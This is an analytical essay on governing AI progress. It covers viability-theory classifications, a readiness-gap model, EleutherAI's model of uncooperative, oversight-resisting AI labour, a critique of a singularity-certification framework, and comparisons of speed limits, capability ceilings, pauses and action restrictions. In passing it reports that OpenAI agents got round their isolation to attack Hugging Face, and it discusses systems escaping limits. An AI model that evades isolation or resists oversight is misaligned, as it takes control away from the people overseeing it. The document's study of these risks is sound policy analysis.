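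A state can be safe because nothing threatens it or because somebody is constantly intervening. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, drew on viability theory to build a classification around this difference. They compare humanity to people in a boat on a network of rivers, some sunlit and some dark. The boat drifts by default, but its passengers can row against the current where it is weak enough.

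In a shelter, the system stays in a desirable state without intervention. In a glade, it would drift into an undesirable state if left alone, but intervention can move it to a shelter while keeping it in desirable states throughout. In a backwater, intervention can also keep the system in a desirable state, but it must continue indefinitely because no shelter can be reached. In a trench, no intervention can return the system to a desirable state.

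In the readiness-gap model, the desirable region (the "sun") is every gap below 6. If the only available policy is to hold capability growth to 1 point a year, the classification depends on how fast capability would grow without the policy.

| Gap | If growth would otherwise be 1.4 | If growth would otherwise be 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5.4 | Safe without a limit (shelter) | Safe only under a permanent limit (backwater) |
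| 5.4 to 6 | A temporary limit is enough (glade) | Safe only under a permanent limit (backwater) |
| 6 to 8.61 | Unsafe, but a temporary limit restores safety | Unsafe, and the limit that restores safety has to stay |
| Above 8.61 | The limit comes too late (trench) | The limit comes too late (trench) |

Testing only whether the limit kept the gap below 6 would give the same results for both growth rates, even though a government could lift the limit after a few years in one case and would have to enforce it indefinitely in the other. If it stopped enforcing the limit when the gap was at its resting value of 1.43, the gap would leave the safe set 7.5 years later.

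Heitzig and colleagues use the term "lake" for a state that leaves two options. Managers can keep conditions desirable by intervening forever, or they can pass through undesirable conditions to reach a "shelter", where conditions stay desirable without intervention. Their example is a transformation of the world's energy system that makes the economy sustainable but temporarily lowers welfare in poorer countries. Calculation can't settle which option is better, because the answer depends on what people value and how far they trust future governments to keep intervening.

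The classification also depends on how the user defines the safe set. In a simple model of the carbon cycle, Heitzig and colleagues require land to hold a minimum amount of carbon. There is a shelter if this minimum is below the level at which the unmanaged system settles, but raising the minimum above that level removes the shelter without changing the physical model. Similarly, in the readiness-gap model at a speed of 1, the gap settles at 1.43, so lowering the largest acceptable gap from 6 to 1.4 removes the shelter.

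In larger models a computer has to find these regions. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* restates the classification in terms of viability theory and uses the Saint-Pierre algorithm. This algorithm covers the safe set with a grid of points, deletes each point from which every permitted step leads outside, and repeats until no more points disappear. To test a target that developers may meet in any way they like, the modeller instead deletes each point from which any permitted step leads outside. With 100 values for each quantity, a model with two quantities has 10,000 grid points and one with six has a trillion, which is one reason the models stay small.

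### Disturbing the model

A target that passes with fixed parameters may fail when they change. Suppose growth stays at 1 point a year, but budget cuts halve k, so safeguards respond half as strongly to any gap. Safeguards can then advance by at most 0.74 points a year, and the gap no longer has a resting point. It leaves the safe set after about 15 years, even though developers obey the speed limit throughout. The gap will eventually leave the safe set if k falls below about 0.68. A speed limit therefore needs a matching commitment to maintain safeguards, or a rule that tightens the limit when they weaken.

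Whether a target works also depends on how it measures speed. Suppose a regulator limits average growth over the whole period to 1 point a year. A company improves its systems by 1 point a year but releases nothing for ten years, while safeguards close almost the entire gap. The company then releases everything at once, and the gap jumps to 10. The company has met the target because its average growth is 1 point a year. But the gap is now above 8.61 and keeps growing even if the company never again exceeds the limit.

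After an eight-year hold, the gap jumps to 8 and barely recovers. It stays outside the safe set for nearly 11 years and takes about 16 years to fall to 4. Immediately after the release, a further shock of 0.7 points would prevent recovery. The company has again met the target. This case corresponds to the burst of emissions in the climate study.

Releasing the stored capability more slowly helps if the release is slow enough. Suppose that after the ten-year hold, the company releases the 10 points evenly over several years while still adding 1 new point a year. If the release takes five years, capability in use grows by 3 points a year, and the gap still passes 8.61 shortly before the release ends. If it takes ten years, the gap peaks at about 7.1, outside the safe set, and then narrows. If it takes 20 years, the gap never reaches 4.

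These results assume that safeguards respond only to systems in use. If the company let outside experts work on the held systems, safeguards could improve during the hold, and the gap at release would be smaller. The regulator could also apply the same limit to every 12-month period, which would rule out the sudden release. A target for the gap itself would cover both weaker safeguards and a burst of releases, but it would require measuring safeguards regularly.

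### EleutherAI's 10 per cent line

Few published models attempt a test of this kind for AI. EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, published one in 2026 about the AI labour used to build new AI systems. Cooperative labour tends to produce systems that support human oversight, while uncooperative labour tends to produce ones that resist it. EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share of more than 10 per cent as high risk, though it calls the exact figure somewhat arbitrary. In the terms used here, the safe set is every state in which the share is at most 10 per cent.

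The share q changes according to

q′ = γ(F_u/F − q)

F_u/F is the uncooperative share of newly produced labour, and γ sets how quickly new labour replaces old. If 5 per cent of existing labour and 9 per cent of new labour is uncooperative, for example, the uncooperative share of total labour rises. Existing uncooperative labour reproduces itself, and about 6 per cent of what cooperative labour produces is uncooperative by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Detection and repair remove some of the new uncooperative labour from both sources.

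With EleutherAI's central estimates, the share starts at 5 per cent and settles at about 25 per cent. Part of this rise occurs because monitoring does not keep pace with misbehaviour, so repairs cover a shrinking fraction of it. If repairs always covered 28 per cent of misbehaviour, as they do at the start, the long-run share would be about 16 per cent. The share crosses the 10 per cent line when AI contributes about ten times as much labour as people, roughly 1.4 years after the two contribute equally.

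The starting share does not affect this outcome. Even if every system were cooperative today, leakage would create an uncooperative pool, and the share would reach the same level. No starting point therefore passes the test at the central estimates, so the model has no "shelter", in Heitzig and colleagues' term. About three times as much monitoring, repairs six times as fast, or leakage at half the estimated rate would keep the share below 10 per cent. The extra effort would have to continue, because the share would drift back up if it stopped.

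EleutherAI also ran the model with many different parameter values, and the share stayed below 10 per cent in 35 per cent of these runs. That figure depends on the ranges the modellers chose, such as leakage from less than 1 per cent to 95 per cent, so it is not a 35 per cent chance of safety. When they also let leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate over time, only 20 to 29 per cent of the runs stayed below 10 per cent. The harm from a brief period favourable to uncooperative systems outweighed the benefit from a brief unfavourable one.

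EleutherAI acknowledges that the model's inputs are weak. The starting share comes from an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5 per cent and a rough assumption that monitoring detects half of all misbehaviour. The model also treats all of this misbehaviour as if it reproduced in later systems, which is mostly untrue today. If only a tenth of it did, the share would settle at around 1.5 per cent, well inside the safe set, so this assumption alone can determine whether the default path passes. The model also assumes that corrections never hit cooperative labour by mistake, and EleutherAI does not trust the model's behaviour far above the 10 per cent line.

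Failure in the model is usually gradual, but only because the rates stay constant. EleutherAI notes that a sudden increase in leakage would cause an abrupt failure. The model's smooth curves are therefore no evidence that a jump is unlikely.

The model also measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than in years, and monitoring, repair and the replacement of old systems all keep pace with that growth. A fast and a slow expansion of AI therefore lead to the same sequence of states, and a speed limit would only change the dates. In practice, some safety work probably takes a fixed number of months. EleutherAI calculated its repair rate from a doubling of AI labour every five months and a halving of known misbehaviour about every four months. If a speed limit stretched the doubling time to ten months and repairs took as long as before, twice as much repair would happen per doubling. To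 test a speed limit, a modeller would have to decide which kinds of safety work speed up with AI.

EleutherAI hopes such models could eventually provide early warnings. Overall, 35 per cent of runs end below the line. The proportion rises to 60 per cent among runs where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour equals human labour, and falls to 29 per cent among the rest. But for every good run there is a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely. Low observed misbehaviour is therefore encouraging, but it cannot establish that the share will stay in the safe set.

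### A framework that claims to certify safety

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, make a much stronger claim. They offer tests on records of capability, electricity use and data transfer that could certify the absence of runaway growth. By runaway growth they mean capability, I, that becomes infinite in finite time. Their basic equation is

dI/dt = a I^p

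Like Jones's equation for fully automated research, it gives exponential growth if p is 1 and runaway growth if p is greater than 1. The proposed test is to estimate p from past data and check whether it exceeds 1.

Passing this test is weak evidence of safety, because growth can be finite and still much too fast. In the readiness-gap model, capability that grows by a constant 3 points a year has a p of 0, since its speed doesn't depend on its level. It would pass easily, but after 4.3 years a speed limit of 1 is no longer enough to control the gap. Exponential growth that doubled capability every week would also pass.

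The statistical test also makes safety too easy to certify. It starts from the assumption that p is at most 1 and rejects this only if the data clearly contradict it. Jafari and colleagues treat a failure to reject the assumption as part of a certificate of safety. Suppose the estimate of p is 1.4 with a standard error of 0.3. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is 0.91, so the test does not reject the safe hypothesis, although the best estimate points to runaway growth. Poorer data make this part of the certificate easier to obtain. A safety test should instead require the upper bound to be below 1, and here it is 1.89. Jafari and colleagues mention a stricter condition of this kind, but their main decision rules don't consistently use it.

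The result can also depend on where the capability scale starts. The paper is wrong to say that p stays the same if someone rescales the benchmark losses behind it. Suppose a score of 1 is growing exponentially, with a p of 1, and someone adds 9 to every value. The score is now 10, but its yearly growth is still 1. If the score rises by 1 per cent, to 10.1, growth rises by 10 per cent, to 1.1. The measured p is therefore 10, although the AI systems are the same. Indexes such as the ECI have no natural zero, so this problem would affect any test that uses them.

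The certificate has a second part, an upper limit on growth derived from physical facilities:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) φ(t)

Here φ depends on the electricity, memory and data transfer available, and Φ describes how growth depends on the capability already reached. Engineers can measure electricity and data transfer, but to convert these measurements into a limit on capability, they also need to know the largest gain in capability that one bit of computation can produce. The paper gives no measured value for this maximum gain, and better algorithms would increase it.

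A cap on electricity alone does not rule out infinite growth, because the equation still allows it at constant power if Φ grows with the square of capability. To rule it out, Φ must grow roughly no faster than capability at every level that AI might ever reach. Jafari and colleagues propose to estimate Φ from past data, but those data cannot show how Φ behaves at capability levels that no AI has reached.

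One of the paper's examples shows how easily such a condition can go wrong. Companies reinvest their profits with increasing returns, so capital becomes infinite at some date T, and capability grows in response. The paper wrongly concludes that capability stays finite if p, which in this example leaves out the effect of capital, is at most 1. The theorem it relies on requires the multiplier a to stay bounded, which it doesn't here. If p is 1 and the growing capital makes the percentage growth rate 1/(T − t), capability is proportional to 1/(T − t) and also becomes infinite at T. If T is five years away, capability will have risen tenfold after four and a half years and a hundredfold after 4.95. A test on the actual capability record would reveal the problem, because the measured p would be 2.

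The guarantees also assume that capability changes without jumps. Jafari and colleagues leave discontinuities, random shocks and interactions between several developers to future work. The test therefore does not cover a sudden release after a long hold, or a group of laboratories that amplify one another's progress when none could do so alone.

The paper claims that power caps, slower processing and evaluation gates can keep growth within safe bounds even when measurements are wrong. It omits, "for brevity", the design of these controls and the full proofs that they would tolerate such errors. Until these are available, a regulator could use the estimate of p as one warning sign among several, but not as permission to proceed.

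## Speed limits, capability ceilings and pauses compared

In 2026, people who build AI began asking for limits on how fast they build it. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement argues that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the time on safety.

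"Slowing down" can refer to different targets. The table compares them by three routes to a sudden jump in risk: accelerating capability, steady growth past a dangerous level, and sudden use of accumulated ability.

| Target | What someone must measure | What it changes in the models | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Capability gained in a set period | Growth rate | Acceleration | Slow growth past a dangerous level |
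| Wait before a new model helps with research | Days since training ended | Feedback delay | The fastest acceleration | Growth past a dangerous level; sudden release |
| Requirements that tighten with the pace | Recent growth across companies | Strength of safeguards | Acceleration, in part | A jump faster than the index can register |
| Capability ceiling | Level of capability | Highest level reached | Growth past dangers above the ceiling | Dangers below it; a burst when it rises |
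| Limits on actions | What a system may do and know | Share of harmful attempts that succeed | Harm from new ability, while the limits hold | Acceleration; escape from the limits |
| Pause in training | Whether training has stopped | Growth rate, temporarily | Acceleration, temporarily | Rapid catch-up; release of existing models |

### A speed limit that a laboratory sets for itself

Tom Davidson proposes a speed limit in Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. A laboratory would work out how fast it could improve its AI while staying safe with its current procedures, and commit not to go faster. If it had to repeat its safety tests after every 3-point gain in capability, and the tests took two months, it could justify a limit of 18 points a year. Cutting the testing time to one month would raise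 that limit to 36.

Davidson has other reasons for a limit besides testing. A limit gives whistleblowers time to speak up and staff time to discover risks that nobody thought to test for. If it is public, it also assures other laboratories that the one bound by it will not suddenly pull far ahead, so they have less reason to rush.

Under the commitment, a laboratory may exceed its limit if it would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor", and it may raise the limit by publishing a new policy. The first exception makes the limit weakest when competition is fiercest, but without it a careful laboratory might lose the lead to a careless one. Requiring proof of the rival's carelessness helps only if someone outside the laboratory judges the evidence. Davidson gives speed limits a somewhat lower priority than information security, control of the AI systems and outside oversight.

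He adds a rule for pausing. He considers AI very dangerous if it makes a laboratory's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the computing power needed to train a given model used to halve each year, for example, it would then fall to an eighth each year. To leave some warning, he thinks the laboratory should pause when it makes three years' worth of progress within 18 months, a twofold acceleration, if this is plausibly due to AI and the laboratory doesn't already have strong protections.

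Such a long measuring period can make the warning late. Suppose the pace starts at its normal level and doubles every year. By the time the laboratory has made three years' progress in 18 months, its pace is 3.2 times normal, which is past the danger level. Davidson allows a shorter test, one year's progress in six months, when AI is very likely the cause. In the same example, this test gives a warning at 2.4 times the normal pace, about four months before the pace reaches three times normal. He suggests measuring every two months, so up to two of those four months could pass before anyone notices.

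METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, mostly because of AI, so Anthropic may already be close to this point. The comparison is loose because METR uses a later baseline and measures capability, not software efficiency alone.

Davidson proposes a direct test for a sudden acceleration. A laboratory could give its AI ten research tasks and argue that a system unable to do five of them unaided cannot greatly speed up progress. The test doesn't have to measure the acceleration, as long as a system that fails it is very unlikely to be able to triple the pace of progress.

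### Limits that governments could impose

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider a cap on capability growth, but they don't specify a number or an index for it. If the cap used a general index, developers could concentrate on skills the index doesn't cover.

Other measures on the list are easier to check. Governments could prepare ways for data centres to pause specific AI research workloads, which would interrupt the feedback while leaving ordinary services running. They could also require developers to test or run automated research systems on networks cut off from the internet. Independent evaluators could examine systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company.

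Chan and colleagues also want governments to respond faster, for example by drafting emergency plans in advance and using AI safely in policymaking. If governments responded faster, fewer rises in risk would count as jumps.

According to the paper, a badly designed mechanism could let a government use the same powers to slow AI research at every company except a favoured one. A cap would then concentrate power, one of the dangers Chan and colleagues want to prevent. This is more an argument for publishing the rule and having independent auditors apply it equally than for having no rule.

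### Slower research with the same feedback

A government could also limit speed indirectly by capping the computing power that companies use to improve their AI. In Burtsev's model, however, a lower baseline speed leaves R_AI unchanged.

Suppose R_AI is 1.5, the feedback takes half a year, and the growing difficulty of research would by itself shrink a laboratory's lead by 63 per cent in a year. With the feedback, the lead doubles about every 2.4 years. If a cut in computing power halves the baseline speed, the lead still doubles, but every 3.8 years. Suppose instead that the laboratory keeps all its chips, but a rule requires people to review more of the changes that AI proposes. If this reduces the share of AI's potential that reaches the research by 40 per cent, R_AI falls to 0.9 and the lead shrinks.

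The extra years still help institutions that need them. A real cut in chips might also weaken the feedback, because the AI systems doing research run on the same chips as everything else. Burtsev's minimal model leaves out this effect. But a regulator who saw progress slow after a cut could not conclude that AI research had stopped amplifying itself. The faster amplification would return once the company regained its chips.

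*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes speed limits against full recursive self-improvement among its five principles for legislation. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic's own version of this wait is 14 days. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the longer wait would apply to significantly stronger models, with limited exceptions for safety work, and a regulator could extend it.

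The following table gives the most a laboratory's lead could grow in a year under Burtsev's upper limit, assuming R_AI is 1.5 and each cycle of improvement takes three months.

| Wait added to each cycle | Largest possible growth of a lead in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1-fold |
| 14 days | 4.1-fold |
| 60 days | 2.7-fold |
| 90 days | 2.3-fold |

R_AI is 1.5 in every row. Amodei's comparison of the wait to a nuclear reactor's control rods is imperfect, because control rods absorb neutrons and so lower the multiplication factor itself, while a wait only increases the time between generations.

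*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves, for a version of Jones's equation, that growth can't become infinite within a finite time if improvements reach the research workforce only after a fixed delay, however high the returns to research are. The proof doesn't cover systems that also have an instantaneous feedback channel. A rule that delayed new models but let AI rewrite its own scaffolding within seconds would leave such a channel open. A company could also divide one large improvement into many, each too small to trigger the delay.

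### Requirements that tighten with the pace

Mehta's proposal, modelled on bank capital rules, would tighten requirements when capability surged rather than fix a maximum speed. Laboratories would then face stricter testing, audits and isolation, and a limit on how fast they could extend deployment. The requirements would relax when progress slowed, which Mehta thinks would help the scheme survive changes of government.

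The signal is a Capability Surge Index. Its main component is the recent rate of change in the leading laboratories' combined risk score, which multiplies effective compute by autonomy and reach. Two faster signals supplement it: whether any system has crossed a declared level in a test of dangerous abilities, and how steeply AI agents' benchmark scores are rising. Bank regulators similarly use a measure of how far credit departs from its usual ratio to national output. The regulator would have to respond publicly to a high reading and give reasons, but the rules would not tighten automatically.

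Mehta's main component measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry, so it doesn't register increases shared across the industry. If every leading company's systems became twice as autonomous within a year, the most autonomous one would still score 1, and the others would keep their positions relative to it. The two faster signals might detect the change, which makes them more important than their supplementary role suggests.

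Companies would also have a reason to game the index. Banks have gamed their own risk calculations by choosing favourable assumptions. International rules now set a floor. If a standard calculation puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at 100, the bank must use at least 72.5, even if its own model gives 50. Mehta wants a similar floor for AI, based on standard tables for autonomy and reach. Companies would publish both their own scores and the standard ones, and outside auditors could check them. This would limit how far companies could understate their scores, but they would still have an incentive to work on abilities the tables don't capture.

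Stricter rules after a surge could also encourage companies to race ahead before the rules tighten, or to hide their progress. Mehta proposes tightening the rules gradually and penalising misreporting. He assumes that the major laboratories comply with whatever rules governments adopt, and leaves rogue developers to other measures. He also points out that a central bank can lend to banks whose buffers have failed, but no institution can do anything comparable about a misaligned AI system that has spread.

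### Capability ceilings

A speed limit only delays dangerous capabilities. If some danger begins 40 points above today's capability, a limit of 5 points a year allows it to arrive in eight years, whether or not safeguards are ready. A capability ceiling allows further progress only once safeguards are ready.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a capability ceiling on 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay. Ya Libnan reports that laboratories would share a limit on how smart a superintelligence may become relative to people, and would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. According to UA.News, the first test would be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing.

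Amodei's principle of pacing also resembles a ceiling. He considers a law that would cap the computing power companies use to raise capability, and another that would ban training or deploying models above certain levels without suitable safeguards. He prefers the ban and would have a public authority set the levels. Unlike most of the companies' release rules, it would apply before training and bind every developer it covered.

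Setting a capability ceiling requires a scale for measuring capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models, with lower scores meaning better predictions. Under the textbook definition, perplexity cannot fall below 1, the score of a perfect model, so OpenAI's figures must use a different scale. Laboratories would have to agree on that scale before sharing a limit.

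The measure has remained informative while many benchmarks have become outdated. But Pachocki concedes that it doesn't directly track the tasks people care about, and that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. A laboratory just below the ceiling would have a strong incentive to invest in those techniques, and its model could then gain a dangerous capability without reaching the ceiling. Results from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Pachocki has not named a first threshold, and Altman and Brockman have not said what would happen to a company that crossed one.

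Raising a ceiling can cause a jump in capability. Suppose a ceiling keeps capability at 180 for two years while companies buy chips and improve their methods. If a regulator then raises the ceiling to 200, the companies might reach it within months. Raising it 4 points at a time, with a minimum wait between steps, would add a speed limit and leave time to stop if the safeguards failed at one level.

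### Limiting actions instead of intelligence

Luuk objects to ceilings more fundamentally. He argues that governments should mainly restrict what AI systems are able to do and what secrets they can reach. For example, a system might need approval from two people, or from someone with a physical key, before it could change critical infrastructure. In the simple formula for the rate of harm, such restrictions reduce the share of harmful attempts that get through, even if the system is capable of completing them.

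He argues that if AI improves itself very quickly, nobody can reduce a running system's intelligence fast enough to enforce a ceiling, and if it improves slowly, restrictions on its actions also have time to work. He adds that a weakened system is less useful, so another developer will build the stronger one. A ceiling also doesn't prevent harm from a mediocre system that has dangerous instructions or too much access.

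The dilemma is weaker than it looks because it compares restrictions set up in advance with a ceiling imposed in the middle of a takeoff. A ceiling that applies before training doesn't require anyone to weaken a running system. The point about other developers is stronger, but a developer who ignores a ceiling could also ignore restrictions on actions. Luuk also accepts that lower intelligence substantially delayed progress in every scenario he simulated.

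Luuk's own remedy is hardest to enforce in digital settings. His simulated perfect searcher needed 902 time units to finish when each test took as long as a physical experiment, but only 9.4 when tests ran at digital speed. He acknowledges that approvals cannot stop a system that gets round them and acts before anyone responds. OpenAI's agents got round their isolation when they attacked Hugging Face. Luuk says that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find, restricting actions is ultimately futile and the only option left is alignment, which means ensuring that the AI has acceptable goals. He doubts the premise. The Hugging Face attack doesn't prove it, but does show that restrictions may fail in practice.

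### What a pause does to risk

A pause sets the growth of capability to zero for a time. Its lasting effect depends on what else changes. System dynamics, a method for modelling stocks and the flows that change them, can show this with two stocks: capability C, and the level L that society's limits and safeguards can handle. Suppose each grows in proportion to the gap between them:

dC/dt = a(C − L)

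dL/dt = b(C − L)

The gap then grows at a rate of a − b. If a is 0.5 a year and b is 0.4, the gap grows by about 10 per cent a year. If b is 0.6 instead, the gap shrinks, and capability levels off after rising by five times the original gap. A larger original gap makes capability rise further, but does not affect whether it levels off.

A one-year pause in the first case lets safeguards continue to improve and closes a third of the gap. If nothing else has changed when the pause ends, the gap is back to its old size four years later. The pause has a permanent effect only if people use it to lower a or to raise b, for instance by building institutions that respond more strongly to problems. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that safety work continues at full strength when no new systems arrive, which may be optimistic.

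*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that rapid catch-up after a pause need not increase risk. Many people worry about such catch-up because chips keep accumulating while training stops. The paper separates the danger of keeping a model at a given capability, which accumulates over time, from the danger of each step to a higher capability. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated hazard, because the early model isn't very dangerous. Afterwards, the laboratory has more computing power and moves faster through the later, more dangerous levels, which reduces the accumulated hazard by 0.201. If the accumulated hazard would have been 1 without the pause, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 63 to 56 per cent, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. Without growth in computing power, the same pause would only add risk.

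This result holds only if the danger per month rises in proportion to speed. Doubling the speed then doubles the danger per month but halves the length of the step, so the total danger for the step is the same. If the danger per month rises with the square of the speed, doubling the speed quadruples it and doubles the total. Danger could plausibly rise this way when safeguards need a fixed number of months for each new level. The readiness-gap model has the same difficulty with a burst of releases, and a speed limit that continued after the pause would address it.

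### The pauses of 2026

Companies' pauses so far have been short and partial. In August, OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the moment to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI companies had no formal agreement. Competitors were free to keep advancing, and METR found rapid progress at Anthropic from August to October.

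On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he denied that a safety incident caused the delay. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment than it had. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by January.

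Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. If capability was growing by 28 index points a year, a complete stop of six weeks would reduce growth by about 3 points, so the actual reduction should be smaller. The transfer of staff may matter more, because it could strengthen safeguards after training resumes. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect. The staff numbers and repaired flaws show what work Anthropic has done, but not how much safer its next model will be.

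Delaying training also leaves existing systems in place. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. If these employees are right, both companies already have unreleased capability, and a pause in training would stop it from growing but would not make it safe to release.

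### Rivals who keep going

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading company and a follower six months behind. If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it within 12 months. If both agree to pause, a follower that broke the agreement at the start is assumed to need 12 months to catch up. After both have complied for 24 months, it would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors who took eight months to discover a violation and organise a response would therefore be in time at first but too late two years later. The longer an agreement lasts, the faster verification needs to be, unless the agreement also restricts the growth of computing power.

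Companies have at least said they are willing to slow down together. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. But President Trump rejected the slowdown and China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but Ya Libnan found no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

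Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants Anthropic to lead and draw other companies towards safer practices, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy encourages rivals not only to copy the safety measures but also to race towards superintelligence. In Burtsev's terms, a leader that shares its methods may strengthen the feedback in the whole network even as it slows its own research.

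Competition authorities could treat a private agreement between companies to slow down as a cartel. A law would avoid this problem, but David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that small developers cannot. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he doesn't say where the cutoff would be, so Sacks's concern remains reasonable until somebody sets one.

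Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. This is a strong objection to limits that a company sets and revises on its own, such as Davidson's. It is weaker against a public rule with outside inspectors, and it doesn't address whether slower progress would reduce risk.

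### The cost of waiting

Slower progress also delays benefits. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years after his death. Chan and colleagues ask governments to weigh the risks of an unchecked explosion against the harm from delay.

Speed limits, pauses and capability ceilings delay beneficial uses of AI by different amounts. Suppose capability would otherwise grow by 15 points a year, and one medical use needs 30 more points while another needs 150. A limit of 10 points a year delays the first by one year and the second by five. A one-year pause delays both by a year, if growth then returns to its old pace. A ceiling 50 points above today's level doesn't delay the first but blocks the second until the ceiling rises.

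Some benefits depend less on general capability than on who pays for the work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could reserve computing power and offer prizes for uses the market neglects, such as treatments for rare or neglected diseases. This could deliver some treatments sooner even under a strict speed limit, because researchers would make better use of existing systems.

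## Choosing a target when the threshold is unknown

A government has to choose a speed limit without knowing exactly where the threshold lies. A limit that is too strict delays useful treatments, while one that is too loose may let capability outpace safeguards. The government can still compare how different limits would perform across the range of possible thresholds, and change its choice as it learns more.

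### Four kinds of uncertainty

In the readiness-gap model, safeguards improve by k g e^(−g/G) points a year, where g is the gap, k sets how strongly safeguards respond when the gap is small, and G is the gap at which they improve fastest. When k is 1 and G is 4, the gap can settle at a constant size only if capability grows by less than 1.47 points a year. Relying on that figure could be a mistake for four reasons.

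| What is uncertain | Example in the model | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values | Is G nearer 2 or 6? | Run the model with many sets of values and rank the parameters by their effect |
| Form of the equations | Do safeguards really weaken when the gap is wide? | Compare rival models |
| Location of the threshold | Above what gap is recovery impossible? | Look for a rule that works for many locations, and rule some out with experience |
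| Present state | Is the gap 1 or 3 today? | Leave a safety margin |

In the model, the equations and their parameters determine the threshold. For some real dangers, the threshold is a separate unknown, because no equation predicts the capability level at which an AI system could, for example, design a new virus.

### Running the model many times

Suppose k is 1 and G is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 6. The gap has a resting point if capability grows more slowly than kG/e. With a speed limit of 1 point a year, G must be above 2.72, which is true in 82 per cent of cases. With a limit of 0.7, G must be above 1.90, so there is a resting point in every case. The limit of 1.47, calculated from the average G of 4, fails in half of all cases. The average can therefore be a poor basis for a limit, even if it is the best single estimate of G.

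With more parameters, a computer draws a random value for each, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The result depends on the probability distribution the modeller chooses. If ranges that cover the same ratio are equally likely, so that G is as likely to lie between 2 and 3 as between 4 and 6, a limit of 1 works in only 72 per cent of cases.

Modellers can then use Sobol indices, which bear the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol, to find out which parameter matters most. A parameter's first-order index is the share of the variance in a result that would disappear, on average, if we learned the parameter's true value:

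S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the result and X_i is the parameter. If Y is the fastest growth that still leaves a resting point, kG/e, and k is also uncertain, between 0.8 and 1.2, then G accounts for 85 per cent of the variance in Y, k for 14 per cent, and their interaction for 1 per cent. If studying G cost the same as studying k, a government should pay for the study of G. But if k could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the two parameters would each account for 48 per cent. So a high index can mean that a parameter has a strong effect or simply that we know little about it.

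Uncertainty in k also weakens the result for the stricter limit. With k between 0.8 and 1.2, a limit of 0.7 fails in about 2 per cent of cases, when k and G are both low.

In its model of uncooperative AI labour, EleutherAI varied the parameters one at a time. The outcome depended more on how often cooperative systems accidentally produce uncooperative ones, and on how well uncooperative systems reproduce, than on whether evasion is easier than detection. Varying one parameter at a time can miss interactions, such as the one between repair speed and monitoring. Even extremely fast repairs leave the uncooperative share at about 8 per cent, because developers can only repair problems that monitoring has found, so faster repairs help more if monitoring also improves.

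### Not knowing the present state

A target can also fail because nobody knows how close the system already is to the edge of the safe set. EleutherAI gets its starting share of 5 per cent by doubling an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5 per cent, on the assumption that audits catch half of all misbehaviour. If audits catch only 30 per cent, which EleutherAI treats as a lower limit, the true rate is 8.3 per cent. If they caught less than a quarter, AI labour would already be over the model's 10 per cent line.

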